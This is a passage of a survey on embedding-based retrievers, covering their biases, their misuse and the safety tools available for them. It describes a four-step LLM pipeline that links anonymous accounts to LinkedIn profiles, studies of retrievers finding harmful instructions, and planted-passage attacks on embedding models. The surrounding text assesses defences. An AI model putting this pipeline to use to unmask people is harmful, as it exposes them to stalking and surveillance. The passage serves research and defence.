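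The embeddings offer better support for a link with training. Huang and colleagues found that rewriting a passage by machine moves its embedding in a fairly consistent direction, which partly matches the direction from irrelevant to relevant passages. If n is that direction, scaled to length 1, they can remove it from a passage's embedding v:

v′ = v − (v · n) n

This method needs no retraining, and across five collections it reduced the preference to between 10% and 67% of its original level, depending on the retriever. Changing the irrelevant examples used in training also reduced the preference, but search quality fell.

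Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, simulated the accumulation of machine-written pages. For each of 1,000 queries, they started with ten real web pages and added 20 machine-written ones, which made up 67% of the pages and about 80% of the top ten results. A chatbot's answers based on these results stayed about as accurate as before, so an operator who checked only accuracy wouldn't notice the change. The experiment used BM25 and a language model as rankers, not embeddings, and the language model that wrote the pages was instructed to optimise them for search. The results therefore don't show how much an encoder's bias towards machine-written text would add.

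### Where the answer appears in the document

Many retrievers do worse when the relevant passage comes late in a document. This could be a serious problem for court opinions, for example, which often state their conclusion at the end.

In *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, Yu, Han and Park (2026) controlled the training data to test whether the bias comes from the data or from the models' design. They divided Wikipedia articles into three equal parts and had a language model write questions that only one part could answer. They kept a question only if three rerankers all clearly matched it to the intended part. They then trained eight language models of different designs on four sets of about 41,000 examples each. The answer was always at the beginning in one set, in the middle in another and at the end in a third. In the fourth, it was equally often in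 each part.

All eight models favoured answers in the position they had seen in training. When the answer came at the very start of a passage, Qwen3-0.6B's search quality was 0.672 after training on beginnings and 0.415 after training on endings. When the answer came late, it was 0.407 after training on beginnings and 0.702 after training on endings.

The researchers measured sensitivity to position as 1 − (worst score / best score). For the version trained on endings, sensitivity was 1 − 0.415/0.702 ≈ 0.41. The balanced training set reduced it to 0.07 and gave higher average search quality than any skewed set. Across all models and position tests, balanced training reduced sensitivity by 56% to 87% compared with the worst skewed set.

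Models probably learn to favour the start of a document because contrastive training rewards anything that separates relevant documents from irrelevant ones, and in MS MARCO the relevant text is usually near the start. Standard tests can miss this bias because some have the same skew. On three common benchmarks, models trained on examples with the relevant text at the beginning averaged 0.393, while those with balanced training averaged 0.345, so a developer who chose by benchmark score would probably pick the more biased model.

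### When a preference is a fault

A retriever has to rank some documents above others, often with only the query to indicate what the searcher wants. A preference is clearly a fault if it makes the results worse and has no basis in what the searcher asked for. Position bias is usually a fault, because a document can answer a question just as well in its last paragraph as in its first. A preference for the expected answer is useful when there is one settled answer, but harmful when the searcher wants something new or a full list.

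Tang and colleagues tested health searches by having a program rewrite 4,999 patients' questions with features of African American Language, a variety of English. The doctor's original answer then ranked lower on average for all six retrievers. The loss was about the same as if the answer had dropped from first to second place in 5% to 10% of searches. The program introduced some errors, which probably exaggerated the effect, but real questions showed a gap in the same direction.

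Political results are harder to judge. Someone who asks about job losses presumably wants articles about job losses, and right-leaning outlets may cover them more. Hiding that difference could mean answering a question the person didn't ask. *PRISM* (2025), which describes a method for representing political bias in embeddings, shows that results with a wider range of political views tend to be less relevant. Whoever balances the results must also decide which views to include, which is itself a political choice.

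But someone who asks about job losses hasn't asked to read only one side, and they can't see which articles a differently worded question would have found. Tang and colleagues accept that tailoring results isn't always harmful, but they worry that confirming people's existing views will deepen polarisation. They didn't measure any effect on readers, and one replaced article in several pairs of searches seems unlikely to change many minds by itself. The effect could matter more if a chatbot turns the results into a single answer, because the user may never look at the list. Search systems could represent subject and political lean separately, as *PRISM* does, so that readers could choose how wide a range of views they want.

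### Does rewriting the query help?

Many systems have a language model rewrite the query before searching. *Masking or Mitigating?* (Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this reduces four biases in six retrievers: preferences for documents that are short, contain the query's exact words, give the answer early or repeat names. The tests used pairs of documents that contained the same answer and differed mainly in one of these features.

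Simple rewriting reduced the measured bias by 54%, more than any other method. But the measure was a t-statistic, which divides the average difference in score by its random variation:

t = average difference / (standard deviation / √number of pairs)

With 200 pairs, an average difference of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.05, t is 5.7. If rewriting makes the scores noisier and doubles the standard deviation, t falls to 2.8, even though the average preference hasn't changed. Goyal and colleagues concluded that noisier scores explained much of the fall in t after rewriting. After simple rewriting, a document's score correlated more than four times as strongly with the position of its answer as before, and roughly twice as strongly with repetition.

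A harder test paired a document that had all four favoured features but no answer with one that contained the answer among unrelated text. Contriever chose the one with the answer in only 0.8% of cases, both with and without simple rewriting.

Other methods have the language model write an imaginary document that answers the query, then search with that text. These reduced the preference for short documents more convincingly. The best result in the harder test was 26%, for a retriever called CoCo-DR, but it required training the language model in advance on the source document, which isn't known before a real search.

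Goyal and colleagues didn't test political lean, expected answers or machine-written text. Searching with an imaginary document could well worsen the bias towards expected answers and machine-written text, since a language model writes the document and fills in the answer it predicts. Rewriting the query neutrally might reduce the political effect, but it could also remove what the person wanted to know. For the health questions, Tang and colleagues translated real African American Language queries into mainstream English, which helped only the weaker retrievers and didn't close the gap.

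Position bias is especially hard to fix by rewording the query, because the system embeds its documents before anyone searches. If the embedding of a court opinion barely reflects the last paragraph, a new query can't add that information. The operator would have to embed the collection again with a better-trained encoder, or split the opinion into smaller chunks.

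## What can someone do with these models on purpose?

Someone can use an ordinary retriever to find instructions for a crime, or use embeddings to find out who runs an anonymous account. In both cases the model works as designed. In a 2025 test, one retriever ranked the matching harmful passage first for 61% of 520 requests, even though it was built from a language model with safety training. Embeddings alone are poor at identifying one person in a large group, but they produce a good shortlist, and a text-generating model can often find the right person on it. Governments also monitor what people post online, but there is little public evidence that they use embeddings to do it.

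### Searching for harmful instructions

*Exploiting Instruction-Following Retrievers for Malicious Information Retrieval* (BehnamGhader, Meade and Reddy, 2025) tested how well retrievers find dangerous material for someone looking for it. The paper used AdvBench, a list of 520 harmful requests about cybercrime, weapons and drugs, misinformation, harassment and other illegal activities.

Real harmful texts are hard to collect, so the team had a language model without strong safety training write an article for each request. They cut the articles into 1,796 passages of at most 100 tokens, mixed these with passages from Wikipedia, and ran the requests through six retrievers. They also tried harmless questions that Wikipedia can answer. The table gives percentages, and a harmful passage counts as right only if it comes from the article written for that request.

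| Retriever | Right harmful passage first | Right harmful passage in top five | Any harmful passage first | Natural Questions, right passage first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | 16.0 | 34.4 | 43.1 | 44.5 |
| Contriever | 50.2 | 71.9 | 90.8 | 40.6 |
| LLM2Vec | 61.4 | 81.9 | 99.0 | 50.9 |
| NV-Embed | 59.0 | 78.5 | 97.5 | 59.6 |
| Promptriever | 49.2 | 78.1 | 99.4 | 50.2 |
| BGE-en-icl | 52.7 | 78.5 | 93.9 | 62.7 |

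The first two columns probably understate how often a searcher would get harmful text. For example, 24 of the requests are about bombs, and a passage from the wrong bomb article counts as a miss. LLM2Vec ranked a harmful passage of some kind first for 99% of requests, so nearly all of its misses were also harmful.

Some newer retrievers also follow instructions, which lets a searcher ask for a particular version of something. To test this, BehnamGhader and colleagues took 50 of the requests and generated ten different passages for each, describing, for example, methods that need different materials. A language model then wrote a detailed query to match each passage. Promptriever gave the matching passage an average rank of 2.09, where 0 is first place. If it had put the ten related passages at the top in random order, the average would have been 4.5, so it was using the details in the query.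 A real search would be harder because the searcher wouldn't have read the passage before writing the query, as the language model had.

### Better search finds more of everything

BehnamGhader and colleagues report that retrievers better at ordinary search were also better at harmful search, but their results for six retrievers are fairly weak evidence for this. BGE-en-icl was the best at Natural Questions but only third at finding the right harmful passage, and Promptriever did slightly worse than the much older Contriever. The correlation between the first and last columns of the table is about 0.48, or 0.35 without DPR.

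A follow-up with the same first author, *LLM2Vec-Gen* (BehnamGhader, Adlakha and colleagues, 2026), has better evidence because it compares encoders that differ mainly in size, built from four sizes of the language model Qwen3. The table shows how often a harmful passage for the request reached the top five results, and a search quality score on BRIGHT, a set of hard but harmless searches. The table also includes LLM2Vec-Gen, a new type of encoder meant to be safer.

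| Parameters (billions) | Harmful search, ordinary encoder | Harmful search, LLM2Vec-Gen | BRIGHT, ordinary encoder | BRIGHT, LLM2Vec-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 31.5% | 25.2% | 10.8 | 11.6 |
| 1.7 | 46.7% | 36.2% | 14.0 | 15.6 |
| 4 | 50.8% | 42.5% | 15.7 | 18.8 |
| 8 | 54.2% | 45.0% | 14.9 | 20.2 |

Larger models found more harmful passages at every step, and they mostly did better on harmless searches too. This is expected, because matching a request to the right instructions takes the same skill whether they are for cooking a meal or making an explosive.

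### Why safety training carried over poorly

LLM2Vec and Promptriever are both built from safety-trained Llama models, yet they put the right harmful passage in the top five for more than three quarters of requests. Safety training mostly teaches a model how to respond, for example by declining to help. An encoder generates no response, and contrastive training rewards it for placing a request close to text that satisfies the request.

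LLM2Vec-Gen tries to bring the response back. First, a language model answers 160,000 ordinary questions, and an existing encoder turns each answer into an embedding e. The new encoder then sees only the question and has to produce an embedding ê close to e, by minimising

‖e − ê‖²

A second part of the training requires the language model to reconstruct its answer from the embedding ê. During a search, the encoder processes the query once and outputs an embedding of the answer it would probably give, without writing that answer. For a harmful request, the likely answer is a refusal, which is less similar to the harmful passage than the request is.

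LLM2Vec-Gen reduced harmful retrieval by 16% to 23%, but its largest model still found harmful passages more often than the smallest ordinary encoder did (45.0% against 31.5%). This may be partly because a refusal usually mentions what it refuses. When BehnamGhader and colleagues examined the embedding of a request for code to steal data from a website, the related words included "illegal" and "security" but also "phishing". The method also protects a collection only if its owner chooses to use it, and someone with their own copy of the texts can use any encoder.

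### What artificial passages can show

The 2025 collection contained an answer to every request by design, so the results don't show how often a retriever would find dangerous instructions in a real archive. A safety classifier confirmed that the passages were harmful, but not that the instructions work. The articles were also easy to find. For the request "Anonymous Cyberbullying App", for instance, there was an article with exactly that title. Without a keyword search for comparison, it is hard to tell how much the embeddings added.

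Retrievers' bias toward machine-written text may also have helped the harmful passages outrank Wikipedia. But it can't explain how LLM2Vec so often found the right passage among 1,796, since all of them were machine-written.

Later work has used real documents. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) found harmful answers in Wikipedia, and chatbots gave the most harmful responses when a retrieved document contained such an answer. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (2026) pairs harmful requests with public web pages. Ordinary collections therefore contain dangerous answers, but both benchmarks focus on what the chatbot writes, so it is still uncertain how often retrievers find real harmful documents.

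BehnamGhader and colleagues also warn in their 2025 study that people could use retrievers to find home addresses and other private details in large bodies of text. They didn't test this, but other researchers have tested whether embeddings can identify people.

### Embeddings of writing style

An authorship embedding represents who wrote a text rather than what the text is about. The model is trained contrastively, as a search model is, but the matching pairs are texts by the same person. It can learn from habits such as punctuation, word length and the use of small words like "the" and "of".

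Rivera Soto, Miano and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Universal Authorship Representations*, trained a widely used model of this kind, later known as LUAR, on comments by a million Reddit users. LUAR turns up to 16 short excerpts from one person into a single list of 512 numbers. To link accounts, an investigator embeds each account's posts and looks for pairs with a high cosine similarity. Comparing 100,000 accounts involves about 5 billion pairs, but the model only has to run 100,000 times. *Contrastive Learning for Authorship Verification* (2026) compares this approach with a model that reads both texts together, as a reranker does.

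Rivera Soto and colleagues also trained versions on Amazon reviews and on fan fiction. The table shows how often the right author was among the top eight candidates.

| Training text | Tested on Reddit | Tested on Amazon reviews | Tested on fan fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 65.6% | 68.9% | 41.6% |
| Amazon reviews | 23.7% | 82.5% | 36.4% |
| Fan fiction | 12.1% | 28.9% | 50.9% |

A model can therefore work well on one site and badly on another. Rivera Soto and colleagues suggest that the version trained on Reddit transfers best partly because Reddit users write about more subjects, so the model has to rely less on topic. *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (2023) cautions that separating style from topic completely may be impossible. For example, a model may link two accounts because both discuss beekeeping.

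How a system compares texts also matters a great deal. Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?*, studied models with the same starting point and the same training data, a collection of academic papers in which topic reveals little about the author. A model that averaged its token embeddings into one vector had a recall of 12% in the top 20 results, while one that compared tokens individually, as ColBERTv2 does, had 49%. The averaging model did worse than E5, an ordinary search encoder that had 17% without authorship training. Habits such as punctuation were about equally easy to read from the internal numbers of all the models, so the difference came from how the models used this information.

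Rivera Soto and colleagues give plagiarism, moderation and forensic work as reasons for building these models, and *Connecting online criminal behavior with machine learning* (2026) uses the technique to link suspected online traffickers through their text and images. The same tool would let a stalker or an employer link someone's anonymous account to their public one.

### From 89,000 accounts to one

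Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, combined embeddings with text-generating models. In their main test, the attacker knows a person's LinkedIn profile and wants to find their account on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers. There were 987 profiles to match and about 89,000 candidate accounts. The attack goes like this:

1. A language model summarises what each person reveals about themselves, such as jobs, places and interests.
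2. An encoder embeds the summaries, and a similarity search picks the 100 accounts closest to each LinkedIn profile.
3. A fairly cheap language model chooses the most likely account from these 100 or decides that none fits.
4. A stronger model compares the chosen account with the profile and gives a confidence score. The attacker ignores matches below a chosen score.

The table shows recall (the share of people whose account the attacker correctly finds) at three levels of precision (the share of the attacker's guesses that are right).

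| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 98% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older method with a fixed list of 332 attributes | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Embedding search only | 26.3% | 16.1% | 4.4% |
| Embedding search, then language models | 54.2% | 50.0% | 45.1% |

The embedding search reduces 89,000 candidates to 100, which makes it affordable for a language model to read them. However, the search is bad at identifying its own wrong matches. When Lermen and colleagues used it alone, they measured confidence by how far the best candidate was ahead of the second best, and that gap can easily be misleading when two people have similar careers. A language model can detect that a candidate finished university in the wrong year.

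The language models also help more when there are more candidates. As the number rose from 1,000 to 89,000, recall at 90% precision fell from 47.6% to 26.6% for the search alone, but only from 68.3% to 55.2% for the full method.

A good shortlist is still essential. In another test, Lermen and colleagues split Reddit users' comments into an earlier and a later part, at least a year apart, and tried to match the two. For about 80% of users, the right person was among the 15 closest of 10,000 candidates, so later steps could identify at most that share. The full attack identified about a third of users at 99% precision.

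This method relies mostly on what people say, so disguising one's writing style would give limited protection. People who reveal more are easier to find. When the team matched Reddit users only by the films they discussed, at 90% precision, it correctly matched 3.1% of people with one film in common between their two sets of posts and 48.1% of those with ten or more.

The success rates probably overstate how well this would work on people who are trying to hide. The Hacker News users had all publicly linked to their LinkedIn profiles, and the researchers removed those links and names before the test. Someone who wants to stay anonymous would presumably give away less. Lermen and colleagues accept this. They suggest that platforms limit bulk downloads and detect automated copying of user data.

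An attacker may no longer need embeddings to identify people who have published a lot. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Iyyer (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 one text at a time, with no list of candidates or web access. The model correctly named the reviewer for 55% of 15,000 anonymous reviews for a 2020 machine learning conference, although the reviews had never been public. It also gave the right username for 69% of comments by very active Reddit users. Success depended on how much of a person's writing the model had seen in training, so embedding search is still useful for finding people who write less or whose texts are in a private collection.

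### One true match among 100,000

Suppose the police compare a threatening letter with 100,000 online accounts, one of which belongs to the writer. Their system wrongly matches an innocent account only 0.1% of the time. The expected number of false matches is

99,999 × 0.001 ≈ 100

Even if the system always finds the writer, the police get about 101 matches, and each has a 1% chance of being the right one. If the writer has no account in the collection, all the matches are wrong. For a match to be 99% likely to be right, the false-match rate would have to be about one in ten million.

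A second check helps a lot. If a language model rejects 99 of the 100 false matches and keeps the true one, each remaining match has a 50% chance of being right. A short list of suspects helps even more, because ten suspects would produce only about 0.01 false matches. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) distinguishes a targeted attack on known suspects from an open-world attack, which must first find candidates.

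Lermen and colleagues studied a related problem, in which many of the people the attacker looks for have no account among the candidates. If π is the share who do have one,

precision = πT / (πT + πW + (1 − π)F)

Here T is the share of these people whom the attacker matches correctly, and W is the share matched to the wrong account. F is how often the attacker claims a match for someone who has none. The team reports that even if only one person in 10,000 has an account to find, the attack would find at least 9% of those who do, at 90% precision.

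The experiment was too small to establish this. With π = 0.0001 and T = 0.09, a precision of 90% requires an F of at most about one in a million. The test included about 5,000 people without a match, so a single false claim would have made F 200 times too high. The estimate must therefore rest on having seen no false claims. Seeing none in 5,000 people is also compatible with a true rate of up to 0.0006 (at 95% confidence), which would make precision about 1.5%.

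Some people are also falsely matched much more often than others. *Quantifying Misattribution Unfairness in Authorship Attribution* (Alipoormolabashi, Patel and Balasubramanian, 2025) searched 111,396 candidates for the writers of 25,000 sets of Reddit posts, and counted how often each candidate appeared in the top ten for texts by someone else. With an ordinary sentence encoder, the person most often wrongly listed appeared 39 times as often as a random ranking would predict. LUAR was much better at finding the right author, but the person it most often wrongly listed still appeared almost ten times as often as expected, and 4,290 people appeared more than twice as often.

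The people most at risk of being wrongly suspected have embeddings near the average of all authors, just as a planted passage works best near the average of its target queries. In the Reddit data, the authors whom the models identified correctly tended to be further from the average author. Someone with an unremarkable style may therefore be harder to identify from their own writing and more likely to be suspected of writing something they didn't.

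### Monitoring what people post

A government could use similarity search to find people who express a certain opinion. It would embed a sentence such as "the immigration raids must stop" and retrieve the closest posts. It could also use a text classifier, which gives each post a probability of belonging to a category, such as threats. Both methods can process far more posts than human readers.

US agencies already monitor social media on a large scale. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has asked private contractors for information about running a 24-hour monitoring programme to support immigration enforcement, according to Techdirt's *How ICE’s Plan To Monitor Social Media Threatens Not Just Privacy* (2025). *ICE social media monitoring faces First Amendment lawsuit* (Krištopaitytė, 2026) reports on documents about two ICE units that monitor public posts. According to one document,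 users can opt out by not posting. The reasoning seems to be that people who post publicly have chosen to let the government read their posts.

Critics say this choice is the problem, because people who fear being watched will stop speaking. Three labour unions sued the Departments of State and Homeland Security in October 2025 over what they call viewpoint-based surveillance. EFF (2025), the digital rights group that brought the case with them, argues that the programme has frightened citizens and noncitizens into silence and made it harder for the unions to associate with their members. EFF (2026) reports that on 1 October 2026 Judge Alvin Hellerstein refused to dismiss the case. The ruling doesn't decide whether the surveillance is illegal.

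*Stop the Chill* (2026), an advocacy piece from Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes growing government use of AI tools to watch the accounts of protesters, students and journalists. "AI tools" could mean many things, and keyword lists and human readers could do much of this work, so the monitoring doesn't prove that an agency ranks posts by their embeddings. The evidence of official interest in the research is firmer. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, paid for part of the study by Alipoormolabashi and colleagues, and several of LUAR's developers worked at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which does research for the US government.

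The calculation for the police and the threatening letter also applies to any agency that uses such a system. Suppose an agency scans 10 million posts a day, 100 of which contain real threats, and its classifier finds 90 of those while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest. It would flag about 10,000 harmless posts each day, and fewer than 1% of the flagged posts would be threats. Many of the errors would probably be jokes, quotations, news reports or posts condemning threats, because these can be about the same subjects as real threats.

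## Which safety tools built for chatbots still work?

Filters built for chatbots work on search systems almost unchanged, because queries and documents are still text. Developers can adapt red-teaming, benchmarks, watermarks and interpretability methods, though few of the results appear in the documentation that buyers read. Refusal training does not apply to an ordinary encoder, which returns a vector for every input. Logs and rate limits also stop working once someone downloads an encoder and runs it on their own computer.

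### Refusing without words

A chatbot can refuse a request by writing a refusal, but an encoder returns an embedding for every input. An encoder with 768-number embeddings outputs 768 numbers even for a question about bombs, so another part of the system has to refuse the request.

The simplest replacement is a score threshold. For example, a search engine can return nothing if the best score is below 0.5. This removes irrelevant results rather than harmful ones, because bomb instructions score high when someone asks for them. The operator could instead embed a list of forbidden requests and reject any query too similar to one of them. If the limit is 0.85, a historian's question about pipe bombs might score 0.88 and be rejected, while a bomb-maker's carefully reworded request scores 0.82 and gets through. A separate classifier run on the query will probably make fewer such mistakes.

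Another option is to change where the encoder places dangerous requests in its embedding space. LLM2Vec-Gen, which embeds the answer a language model would probably give, reduced harmful retrieval by 16% to 23% without performing worse on ordinary tasks. BehnamGhader and colleagues report that their largest version averaged 61.9 on a general benchmark, compared with 56.8 for the encoder it learned from, although a version trained on labelled data scored 65.7.

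The effect was much larger in image search. Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *ShieldCLIP*, retrained CLIP, an encoder that places images and captions in the same space so that people can search for pictures with words. They kept an unchanged copy of the original encoder, E₀, as a reference. If x is a harmful input and c(x) is a harmless version of it, the new encoder E should satisfy

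E(x) ≈ E₀(c(x))

A violent caption then gets roughly the same embedding as a peaceful caption about a similar scene, while safe inputs should keep their old embeddings. The team created 195,000 training examples, each with a real image and caption and a generated image and caption meant to be harmful. They labelled each generated image and caption separately because 39% of the generated pairs combined a safe item with an unsafe one. For instance, a caption about fraud may produce a picture of an ordinary office.

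The table shows how often a harmful query returned a harmful item first, for the original encoder and three settings of the new one. The last column shows the effect on ordinary use, measured by how well images from a generator that uses the encoder match harmless captions (higher is better).

| Encoder | Harmful image first, text query | Harmful caption first, image query | Match with harmless captions |
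|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 95.2% | 95.4% | – |
| ShieldCLIP, mild | 18.9% | 34.5% | 0.258 |
| ShieldCLIP, recommended | 3.5% | 20.8% | 0.255 |
| ShieldCLIP, strict | 1.5% | 8.2% | 0.241 |

These queries came from the same generation process as the training data, so the results may be better than they would be for real users' queries. On an older collection, 14.4% of text queries still returned a harmful image first. The test also needs to cover both directions of search, because one simpler version of the training cut harmful results to 0% for text queries but raised them to 100% for image queries.

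Like LLM2Vec-Gen, ShieldCLIP protects a search service only if the operator installs it. It would also be a poor choice for content moderation, because software that detects threats by their embeddings would presumably miss a threat whose embedding is close to those of harmless messages.

### Filters on queries and documents

Many chatbots have a separate classifier that checks the user's message and the reply. A search system also takes in text and returns text, so the same kind of classifier works without changes. BehnamGhader and colleagues used Llama Guard, which Meta built to check chatbot conversations, to confirm that the passages in their retrieval test were harmful.

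A search operator can reduce the number of checks by checking documents before indexing them instead of checking the results of each search. With 10 million documents and 100 million searches a day, this takes 10 million checks in total, whereas checking the top ten results of every search would take up to a billion checks a day.

Checking a document in advance means judging it without knowing who will read it or why. A page on how a past poisoner chose the dose could be history for one reader and instructions for another. Harm is hard to judge even when the question is known. *RAG-Safety-Bench* manually reviewed chatbot answers that automatic judges had passed as harmless and found some that the judges probably should have flagged, mostly about historical events and nonviolent crimes. A filter for harmful content also won't catch a wrong phone number on a page about a bank, or an address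 that is dangerous only because a particular person is looking for it.

A query filter can also control whether the system searches. *When Retrieval Helps* (2026) tested this on a chatbot that answers mental health questions. Retrieving documents for every question made the chatbot fail more often on questions designed to provoke unsafe answers. A selective version retrieved documents for only 7.5% of those questions and failed as often as the chatbot did without retrieval.

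Text filters can't work if a company receives only embeddings, because there is no text to check. The company could train a classifier on the vectors, but that is attribute inference, the same technique someone who stole the vectors would use. A customer who encrypts the vectors to prevent such inference also prevents this kind of moderation.

### Red-teaming a ranking

Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. Chatbot testers write prompts and judge whether the replies are harmful. Retriever tests are easier to score because testers can check whether a planted passage reached the top ten results. But these tests need documents as well as prompts, so a list of chatbot requests like AdvBench isn't enough.

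Outside researchers can test commercial encoders in this way. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) attacked eight embedding models, some available only through a paid service, on 11 datasets. It found the same weakness in models of different designs and sizes, and describes the attack as cheap. In another test, which used images as queries, a few added words made a planted text appear in the results almost every time.

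Testing the encoder alone can be misleading, though, because chunking and reranking stop many planted passages that weren't written to get past them. A company therefore needs to test its complete system, with attackers who know how it works. Name-swap audits of hiring software are also a form of red-teaming and need the same care about random variation.

### What the standard benchmark leaves out

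Most developers compare encoders on the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), which *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* calls the de facto reference. According to *Bagging-Based Model Merging for Robust General Text Embeddings* (2026), the benchmark's current English version has 41 datasets in seven categories: retrieval, reranking, classification, clustering, matching pairs of texts, scoring their similarity, and summarisation. None of these measures how much of its source text an embedding leaks, how easily a planted document can rise in search results, or how often a harmful request succeeds. Chung, Kerboua and colleagues, who help to run the benchmark, write in *Maintaining MTEB* (2025) that it doesn't address bias and has limited coverage of subjects such as health.

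Adding a safety test to the average would have little effect on a model's overall score. If resistance to inversion became the 42nd dataset, a model whose score on it fell from 100 to 50 would lose only 50/42 ≈ 1.2 points overall. Slightly better results elsewhere could make up for that, so safety scores need a separate column.

A high average can also come from practice on the test. Chung and colleagues therefore publish a "zero-shot score" for each model:

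z = 1 − (benchmark datasets used in training / all benchmark datasets)

The encoder e5-mistral-7b-instruct trained on 2 of the benchmark's 41 datasets, so its score is 95%, the share it did not train on. On the older English version, the top models had trained on benchmark tasks. Any public safety benchmark would probably have the same problem, and a model trained on AdvBench might still retrieve harmful passages for requests that aren't on its list.

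Newer benchmarks fill some of the gaps. RTEB, a related set of retrieval tests, covers law, finance and healthcare, but it measures only whether a system finds the right document, not who is harmed when it fails. *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026) rewrites test texts in other styles, lengths and languages, and compares 16 models on 32 datasets. Models differed widely in which changes lowered their scores, which the overall rankings hid, and larger models weren't generally more robust. These differences matter for fairness because a model that handles a dialect poorly will serve that dialect's speakers worse.

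### Logs and rate limits

Logging works for search engines as it does for chatbots. A chatbot company can read its logs, notice that an account keeps asking about explosives, and close the account, and a search engine's operator can do the same with queries. The operator can also limit how many searches an account makes, which slows down attackers who test whether documents are in the collection or train a substitute ranking model. However, the logs contain people's private questions, and if the company also stores embeddings of those questions, it has to protect them too.

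The provider of an embedding service learns less from its logs than a chatbot provider does. It sees the texts that customers send but not what they do with the vectors, and honest customers often send millions of texts to build an index. Zero2Text, the inversion attack that needs no training, uses about 2,180 queries to recover the text behind each stolen vector. A limit of 10,000 queries a day would hold an attacker to four or five recovered texts a day, but would also make the service useless to anyone with a large archive. Looking for unusual patterns, such as thousands of nearly identical fragments, seems more practical than a low limit.

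When people run a downloaded model on their own computers, the provider receives no requests to log. Google's *EmbeddingGemma* advertises that the second version of this open model runs offline on ordinary processors. This protects privacy because a hospital can embed its notes without sending them anywhere, but it also means that a stalker can use the model without the provider having any record of it.

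### Watermarks that prove copying

A text watermark is a hidden pattern in a chatbot's choice of words that lets a detector recognise machine-written text. Embeddings don't need this kind of detection, because they are lists of numbers that are always produced by machines. Providers of embedding services instead want watermarks to prove that a competitor has copied their model. The competitor does this by sending many texts to the service and training a new encoder to reproduce the vectors it returns.

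According to *Watermarks for Embeddings-as-a-Service Large Language Models* (2025), a watermark has to carry over to the copied model and survive attempts to remove it, without making the embeddings less useful. GeoMark, a method that Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Localized Watermarking for Copyright Protection in Embedding-as-a-Service*, tested on OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, works like this:

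1. The provider picks the embedding of an ordinary text as a secret target, w. It also picks five other embeddings, called anchors, that are far from w and from one another.
2. When a customer sends a text, the service checks whether its embedding e is among the 4% closest to any anchor. If so, the service returns a slightly shifted vector, (e + 0.4w) / ‖e + 0.4w‖.
3. A copier who trains on these vectors teaches the new model the same shifts.
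4. The provider sends the suspect model texts from near the anchors and texts from elsewhere. If the model places the first group unusually close to w, it is probably a copy.

For example, if e has a cosine similarity of 0.70 with w, the shift raises it to 0.84. The returned vector still has a similarity of 0.98 with e, so a customer would hardly notice the change.

Chen and colleagues compared GeoMark with three older methods on four datasets. The table shows whether the provider could still prove copying after the copier tried to remove the watermark.

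| Method | Finding and removing suspicious vectors | Paraphrasing the texts | Shifting or cutting the list of numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| WARDEN | Failed on one dataset | Failed on one dataset | Worked |
| EspeW | Worked | Failed on one dataset | Worked |
| WET | Worked | Worked | Failed on all four |
| GeoMark | Worked | Worked | Worked |

The other danger is false accusations. The test counts a model as a copy if the result would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, so a provider that tested 100 honest competitors would accuse about five. Even GeoMark's weakest result would occur by chance less than 0.2% of the time, so the limit could be stricter. The team also tested a rival method, *RegionMarker* (2025). Their rebuilt version wrongly indicated a watermark on three of the four datasets, but it may have differed from the original software, which wasn't available. *Rotation, Scale,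 and Translation Resilient Black-box Fingerprinting for Intellectual Property Protection* (2025) proposes identifying copies by a fingerprint meant to survive changes such as rotating all the vectors.

Watermarks work after a redesign, but they protect the provider's business, not the people whose texts are in the database. An attacker could use a copied encoder to practise inversion without leaving a trace in the provider's logs. The watermark wouldn't reveal this if the attacker kept the copy private, because the provider has to query the copy to test it.

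### What the model cards report

A model card describes what a model is for and how it performed in tests. Makers of leading chatbots usually also publish long safety reports, with results on harmful requests, red-teaming and dangerous skills such as hacking. This format doesn't depend on generated text, so it would work for encoders unchanged, but the documents published for encoders contain much less.

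Google DeepMind's *EmbeddingGemma model card*, one of the more detailed model cards, lists bias, misuse and privacy violations as risks. It states that Google filtered child abuse material and some personal information out of the training data. The only measured results it reports are MTEB scores. For example, cutting the embedding from 768 numbers to 128 lowers the English average from 69.67 to 66.66. A shorter vector might also reveal less of the original text, which a hospital would want to know, but the card has no figures on leakage, bias or planted documents. It encourages continuous monitoring for bias and advises developers to use privacy-preserving techniques.

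Choi and Duerig (2026) announced Google's hosted model in *Gemini Embedding 2*, and it has been available in preview since March 2026. The company's reference page, *Gemini Embedding 2 model*, lists the input types, the 8,192-token limit and the possible vector sizes, but no safety results. OpenAI's *Vector embeddings*, the guide to its text-embedding-3 models, explains how to shorten their vectors of 1,536 or 3,072 numbers. OpenAI's *Embeddings FAQ* still describes these models, released in January 2024, as the company's newest. Outside researchers ran the inversion tests on text-embedding-3-small.

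Google publishes more about other models that aren't ordinary chatbots. Its model card for Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model for robots, includes a section on ethics and safety (Google DeepMind, 2026). In the card, Google DeepMind tells users not to rely on the model for safety-critical work, such as in healthcare or transport. The developer of an encoder could use a similar card to warn against ranking job applicants with it without an audit, and to report the results of a name-swap test.

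### Looking inside a retriever

Interpretability research tries to explain how a model arrives at its output. Researchers developed many of its methods on text-generating models, but they work on the numbers inside a model, so they need only modest changes for an encoder.

#### Where gender enters the score

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* (August 2026), Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff looked for the parts of five small retrievers that make gender affect a document's score. They used 118 search queries for which gender should be irrelevant. Each query came with documents in three versions, identical except for their use of male, female or neutral words.

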